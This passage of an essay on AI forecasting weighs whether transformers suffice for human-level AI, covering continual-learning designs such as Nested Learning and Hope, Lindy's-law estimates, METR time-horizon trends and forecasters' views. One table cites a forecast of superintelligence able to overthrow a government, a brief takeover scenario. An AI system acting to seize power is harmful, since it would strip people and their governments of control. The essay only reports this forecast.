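Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, went further in that direction. They compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In a transformer, attention takes in every new token and the feedforward layers never change after training. Nested Learning adds speeds in between. It uses a chain of feedforward blocks, and block l updates its weights once every C⁽ˡ⁾ tokens:

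θ⁽ˡ⁾ ← θ⁽ˡ⁾ − Σ λ∇ℓ(θ⁽ˡ⁾; xₜ), summed over the last C⁽ˡ⁾ tokens

One block might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. The fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly. When one of them overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can recover it.

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presents a proof-of-concept model, Hope, that combines these blocks with a version of Titans. Hope doesn't use attention, so it replaces the transformer. The language comparison used models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The last two rows come from separate tests of how well a model finds facts in a given text.

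| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Average of common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding facts, SWDE | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| Finding facts, FDA | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope predicted text better, but the transformer was better at finding exact facts, sometimes by a wide margin. Other models without attention have the same weakness.

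In the most relevant experiment, Behrouz and colleagues took existing Llama 3 transformers with three and eight billion weights, kept the attention layers, and converted the feedforward layers into blocks that update at different speeds. The models then had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. An ordinary Llama could learn either language alone, but when it was given both in turn, its performance fell almost to its level after pretraining. With three extra levels of memory, the converted model did nearly as well on both languages as the ordinary model had done on each one separately.

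This is evidence that a change of design can reduce forgetting. But the models are small by current standards, learning two languages is much less than learning from years of work, and Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". They expect any network of limited size to forget some things to make room for others. The Llama experiment also suggests that most of the transformer might be kept. The converted model keeps the attention layers and starts from the trained weights, and the main difference is that some of its weights keep changing while it runs.

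### Paid work as a test

Most of these benchmarks isolate one ability, but the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

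A rise of this size in 13 months strongly suggests that language models can do more than solve tidy problems with a single right answer. A freelance project can involve a vague brief, many files and choices that no automatic check can settle. Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of the projects in the index, so models may still lack many of the abilities this work requires.

The rise is weak evidence about architecture, because the models' undisclosed designs, training, harnesses and tools may all have improved over the same period. The index is also not a demanding test of lasting learning. A freelancer gets the brief and the files with each new project, so an agent that remembers nothing from last month can still compete. Separate projects can't measure the advantage an employee gains from working with the same clients for two years.

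### A slower kind of thinking

In early 2025, Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking* argued that people have a mode of thought outside System 1 and System 2. A person may struggle with a problem for hours or days, give up for the moment, and then think of the answer while walking the dog, which psychologists call the incubation effect. The essay says that reasoning models work through problems step by step and lack such creative leaps.

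The essay suggests that the brain might run a very long chain of thought in the background, or might reason in something like a network's hidden states. It argues that hidden states probably couldn't keep a train of thought coherent for days, because small errors would build up, whereas writing a token rounds them off. It also considers a separate mechanism for insight unlikely, since evolution would have had trouble producing one that people use so rarely.

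Educating Silicon's preferred explanation is that the brain keeps learning while it works on a problem. A neural network that has only memorised its training examples sometimes suddenly finds the general rule after much more training, a change called grokking. A flash of insight might be the same thing, in which case a model with frozen weights couldn't have one, however long it wrote.

The remedy would be to train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In one method, the model generates easier variants of the problem, practises on them with reinforcement learning, answers the original question and then returns to its old weights. Training takes more computation than answering, and much of the hardware that runs models isn't set up for it. Discarding the changes afterwards avoids catastrophic forgetting and means the developer doesn't have to test a constantly changing model for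 safety, but the model doesn't retain what it learned.

Educating Silicon's argument rests largely on introspection, and the essay admits that this kind of thinking may not be universal among adults. Its starting point is also weaker since 2026, when OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a new construction that looks from outside like a creative leap. It is unclear whether the model learned while it searched. Even if the essay is right about insight, it says that continued training "requires no new machinery", so an ordinary transformer could do it.

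### Have the critics moved the standard?

People who expect transformers to reach human level sometimes complain that critics name a new missing ability whenever models acquire the last one. The record is mixed:

| Ability | An early statement of the problem | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Bengio, 2019 | Often good in context, slow in the weights |
| Retaining a concept from one explanation | The argument about search and memory, 2020 | Possible only through notes, retrieval or more training |
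| Planning towards a new goal | LeCun, 2022 | Works for tasks of about a day |
| Recovering from mistakes | Dziri and colleagues, 2023 | Common within a chain of thought, less reliable across a long job |
| Insight after days of incubation | Educating Silicon, 2025 | Disputed |

Four of the five problems were on record before the first reasoning model appeared, so critics didn't invent those four to explain away its success. In 2024 a common objection was that language models couldn't reason about unfamiliar problems at all. Critics who now stress the lack of lasting learning have a different and stronger case, but they should concede that the earlier objection failed.

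It is also unclear whether lasting learning is part of deliberation. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking by working memory and cognitive decoupling, neither of which requires new long-term memories. A person with anterograde amnesia can still work through a puzzle in one sitting. But the same person would have great difficulty with a year-long research project, and the strong form of the claim has to cover both kinds of task.

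Failure at such a project would count against the strong form only if the architecture caused it. A better notes file or regular retraining might be enough to fix the problem without changing the transformer. The direct test would give a frozen transformer with good notes and a model like Hope the same long series of related jobs, with equal size and training, and compare their gains. Asawa and colleagues have invited other researchers to expand the benchmark with systems that update their own weights, which would be a first step toward this test.

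## How do forecasts depend on the assumption?

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether lasting learning needs a new design, so forecasters have to guess. Let p be the chance that current designs are enough for human-level AI, meaning transformers with better training and small modifications. Let F(t) be the chance that human-level AI arrives by date t if they are enough, and G(t) the chance that it arrives by then if they aren't. The overall forecast is

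P(by t) = p · F(t) + (1 − p) · G(t)

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 60% and G is 10% for the end of 2030. A forecaster who puts p at 80% gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, and one who puts p at 20% gets 20%. If G were 50% instead, their forecasts would be 58% and 52%. The gap between two forecasts is the difference in p multiplied by F − G, so when F and G are close, two people can disagree strongly about the transformer and still expect human-level AI at about the same time.

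The formula also shows that forecasts don't depend on what counts as a new architecture. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an ordinary transformer is enough, a 30% chance that AI needs a looped one, and a 30% chance that it needs something quite different. Suppose also that the chances of success by 2030 in these three cases are 60%, 50% and 10%. Someone who regards looping as a small modification has a p of 70%, and someone who regards it as a new design has a p of 40%. Both arrive at a 42% overall chance of success by 2030, because reclassifying the looped transformer changes F and G as well as p.

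### The case that a new paradigm would cause little delay

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that G is not far below F. He is responding to people who conclude that human-level AI must be far off because language models can never reach it. How long a successor would take to arrive depends on how much of the present approach it would share. Besides the transformer and chain of thought, his list of landmark discoveries includes neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and chatbots in 2022. He thinks sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually believe the field went wrong with the transformer and language models. In that case, the missing discovery would be about as large as the transformer, which has lasted nine years.

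To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. One way to derive the rule is to assume that we are looking at the transformer era at a random moment. If the era lasts T years in total and a of them have passed, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The era has at least x years left when T is at least a + x, which means that the fraction is at most a/(a + x). So

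P(at least x more years) = a / (a + x)

With a = 9, this probability is one half when x is 9 and three quarters when x is 3. The median wait is therefore nine more years, with a one-in-four chance of three years or less. For a discovery as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance of about five or less. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to suffice think it will take about three to five years.

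That comparison slightly favors his case because it sets one group's optimistic estimate beside the other group's central one. At the median, needing a new paradigm would still add years. But the rule gives a 4/13 chance, or 31%, of a new paradigm by the end of 2030. If G is 31% and F is still 60%, lowering p from 80% to 20% reduces the forecast from 54% to 37%, a drop of 17 points instead of 30.

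### How far to trust the rule

Alexander's list is too short to test the rule. The gaps between its later entries range from two years to 43. In 2009 the multilayer perceptron had lasted 42 years, so the rule implied about a 2% chance that deep learning would arrive within a year, which it did.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date:

| Last discovery that human-level AI would share | Years since | Median wait | One-in-four chance within | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2040 |
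|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with a successor to chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 8 months | 67% | 88% |
| Deep learning, with a successor to the transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years | 31% | 61% |
| Multilayer perceptron, with a successor to deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 5 years | 20% | 47% |
| Neural networks, with a successor to the multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 20 years | 6% | 19% |

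The rule doesn't show which starting date is right, so a sceptic could also count from when the unsolved problem was first described instead of from when the current design was introduced. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, 37 years ago, so the median wait for a solution is 37 more years, with a one-in-four chance of 12 or less.

Years may be the wrong unit for measuring an era, because far more people work on AI now than in 1989. If we measure by research effort instead, the chance that an era lasts until total effort has grown k-fold is 1/k. If total effort doubles every three years, the median wait for the era to end is about three years, whichever early starting date we choose. Alexander mentions this growth as a reason to expect a new paradigm sooner than his rule implies, but adds that in the past the growth has roughly cancelled out the fact that discoveries get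 harder to make.

Little of this effort may go into finding a replacement, since Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, then progress at the old rate. This requires a suitable proposal to exist already, and designs such as Hope have passed only small tests. The first new paradigm might also fail to supply the missing ability. If only half of such discoveries would supply it, the 31% forecast for 2030 falls to about 15%.

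Alexander's most doubtful assumption is that a new design would need little time to reach full size. He says the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that companies have now built the computers needed. The 2022 argument that System 2 needs little new contained a similar claim. Its author was over 90% confident that existing hardware was enough for human-level AI with the right software, so one round of research papers might be all it took.

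The history of reasoning models suggests a longer delay. OpenAI took more than a year to get from the mid-2023 results that Pachocki recalls to o1, and that change didn't even need a new architecture. A different core design would also need new software, tests at several sizes and possibly different chips. If the delay is d years, the chance of human-level AI within x years becomes

G(x) = (x − d) / (a + x − d)

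With a = 9 and a three-year delay, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 falls from 31% to 10%, while the chance by the end of 2040 falls only from 61% to 55%. Alexander's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect human-level AI by 2040 than by 2030.

### Could AI find the new design?

Both estimates assume that people do the searching. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to do it. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

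Patel changed his mind partly because of AI's success in mathematics, where one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes that AI has done better at settling well-defined questions than at producing new theories, but thinks this matters less in AI research. A mathematician wants to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and it can measure both.

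The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already knew that attention could carry information across long texts and allow more parallel training. If so, discovering it largely meant combining known ideas and testing the result, which current models do well.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up this work. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for three months. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's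 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI doubled the speed of the search, four years would count as eight in Alexander's rule, and the chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2030 would rise from 31% to 8/17, or 47%. The three-year delay would shrink to 18 months, and the chance with the delay included would rise from 10% to 36%. This calculation is generous, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, and faster improvement of an existing design doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery of a new one.

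Two things could slow the search. A new design may show its advantage only in large training runs, as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM suggests, and having more researchers doesn't let a company do more of those runs. Choosing which designs to test at that scale also takes judgement, which is harder to train than skill at problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

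AI could also lack the ability it needs to search for a new architecture. If inventing one requires a researcher who learns from months of failed experiments, a model that retains nothing except its notes may be poor at it. If it mainly requires thousands of short, well-measured experiments, the lack of lasting learning may not matter much. Patel leans towards the second view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, a forecast that needs only a high G in the formula.

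### Forecasts that expected reasoning soon

The 2022 argument came with its author's median forecast of about 2030 for human-level AI. That median would have been the 2080s or later in 2008, and it was about 2050 after the Go-playing program AlphaGo. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 bore out the argument's claim that extra computing steps would bring deliberate reasoning. Its prediction of better architectures has been less successful. Modified transformers still lead four years later, though hybrids and looping are steps toward such architectures.

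Bengio's forecast shortened just as sharply. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In 2023 he revised this to 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence.

Bengio gives two reasons, which affect different parts of the formula. First, GPT-4 had made visible progress on System 2 abilities, although its design had probably not changed fundamentally. This raised p. Second, he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap, which raised G. The progress did continue without a new core design, as the first reason implied. The second reason has less support, because o1 and R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

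By November 2024, Bengio thought AI might be about to reach human-level reasoning. In his *Financial Times* article *AI can learn to think before it speaks* (Bengio, 2024), he based this on o1, which scored 83% on the AIME, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o. He noted that o1 still struggled with complex planning. He also expected better programming and scientific skills to speed up AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic support that prediction.

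Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), or tenfold together. The rest of the progress would come from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the forecast as a total gain of about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, between GPT-4 and 2027.

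Aschenbrenner counted longer thinking as one kind of unhobbling. He suggested that models could use millions of tokens on a problem, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to correct errors, plan and search for solutions. One reader objected that keeping the model on track was the whole problem, and that Aschenbrenner had only restated it. The objection was reasonable in June 2024, but o1 appeared three months later. The first reasoning models also used little reinforcement learning, which by one estimate added about 1% to the cost of training.

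A forecast can be right about reasoning and still be wrong about the date. Aschenbrenner's forecast also depended on computing power and algorithms continuing to improve, and on nothing else being missing. Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that assumptions like these deserved more scrutiny. It is not yet 2027, and Bengio's range runs for another 17 years.

### How the sceptics fared

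*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* replied to Aschenbrenner by saying explicitly that such forecasts depend on p. It pointed to language models' failures at planning, scheduling and unfamiliar visual puzzles. It argued that people should doubt forecasts that extend straight lines on graphs if these failures showed a fundamental limit that software around the model couldn't overcome. This was a sensible way to frame the question, and most of the evidence since then counts against such a limit. For example, models now solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

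Some sceptical forecasts used evidence that was already out of date. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes models that couldn't follow an instruction to ask only one question at a time. Its author hadn't tried OpenAI's reasoning models on this task, and the newer GPT-4.5 seemed to succeed in a brief test.

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 was released, a sceptic made a more careful case. The sceptic estimated that the best models could manage about four reasoning steps that each depend on the one before, whereas human-level research needs hundreds or thousands. Even if progress continued smoothly, the sceptic expected human-level AI to take more than ten years, and perhaps 15. This was a claim about F, and it didn't assume that language models must fail. The sceptic also said that a paradigm shift would change the argument.

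In the discussion that followed, another participant extrapolated from the length of tasks models could complete. If they could do half an hour of mathematics and the length doubled every six months, they would reach 64 hours in about three and a half years. The sceptic replied that no fixed doubling time was plausible, and expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. But the sceptic conceded that reasoning in long chains might be a single trick, and that learning it could take models from four steps to a thousand in two years. The sceptic thought two or three years would largely settle the matter.

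Less than two years later, the "single trick" view looks much closer to the truth, at least for problems with checkable answers. The sceptic also thought that inventing new concepts for later reasoning to build on was harder than deduction, and that a model might not manage it without changing its weights. That doubt has held up better. Patel quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

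### What METR's time horizons add

The participant in that discussion was using a measure, the time horizon, that METR had not yet published. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days. He had seen reasons to expect eight-hour horizons by August, but models didn't reach them, so he described progress as only somewhat above the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving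 rapidly*, found in November that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had reported that rate early in 2026, but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold by raising it from 1% of the computation used for pretraining to 100%, but can't repeat that increase without a much larger total budget. By November the slowdown had not appeared.

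Single measurements are less reliable than the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, she called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although the tasks had changed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

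The doubling time affects forecasts more than the current horizon does. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that horizon around September 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and around the middle of 2030 if it doubles every seven months. If the true current horizon were 2.3 times longer or shorter, the 2028 date would move by only about four months.

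Alexander recommends extrapolating the trend because it already includes whatever changes developers made along the way, so the forecast doesn't require a position on architecture. But anyone who thinks that transformers lack something essential for long projects should expect the trend to slow at some task length between a day and a year, where a person would rely on what she had learned in earlier weeks. The measurements up to 27 hours show no such slowdown, but they can't rule one out for longer tasks.

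They also cover a limited range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would take longer than an experienced employee. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a hundred times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the current rate.

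### What forecasters disagree about now

Forecasts in November 2026 differed widely. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz reports the shortest of the forecasts below. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts come from a discussion in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | One-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |
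| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", the idea that better AI could use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data efficiently enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to this happening in the next three years. Their disagreement is about compute and data, so it would remain even if both were certain that the transformer was enough.

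Kokotajlo grants that current systems have limitations, such as needing far more data than people do. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and expects many of the limitations to disappear soon afterwards. If he is right, p makes little difference to the date. If Erdil is right that research with fixed resources speeds up only modestly, a missing component would cause a longer delay, and p would matter more.

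Part of the remaining gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. Full automation includes physical work, which requires robots as well as reasoning. Erdil does not expect slow progress in the near term. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

The other disagreements also affect different parts of the formula:

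| Disagreement | Part of the formula | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Can a transformer keep what it learns from experience? | p | Architecture, partly deployment |
| How soon could researchers find and scale up a replacement? | G | Architecture and compute |
| Will time horizons keep growing tenfold a year? | F | Compute, especially for reinforcement learning |
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to judgement? | F and G | Training data and rewards |
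| Can AI speed up research on a fixed stock of chips? | F and G | Compute and data |

Deployment appears in the first row because companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Participants in the 2025 discussion pointed out that developers can train a transformer while people use it. But serving one fixed model to many customers spreads the cost, keeps the model's behaviour predictable and stops it from leaking one customer's data to another. A developer could instead give each customer a small set of extra weights, a few per cent of the model's size, and train only those. One participant doubted that this would be enough for real continual learning. If it is enough, developers will offer lasting learning when customers want it and can afford it, and the forecast should depend more on prices and privacy rules than on architecture.
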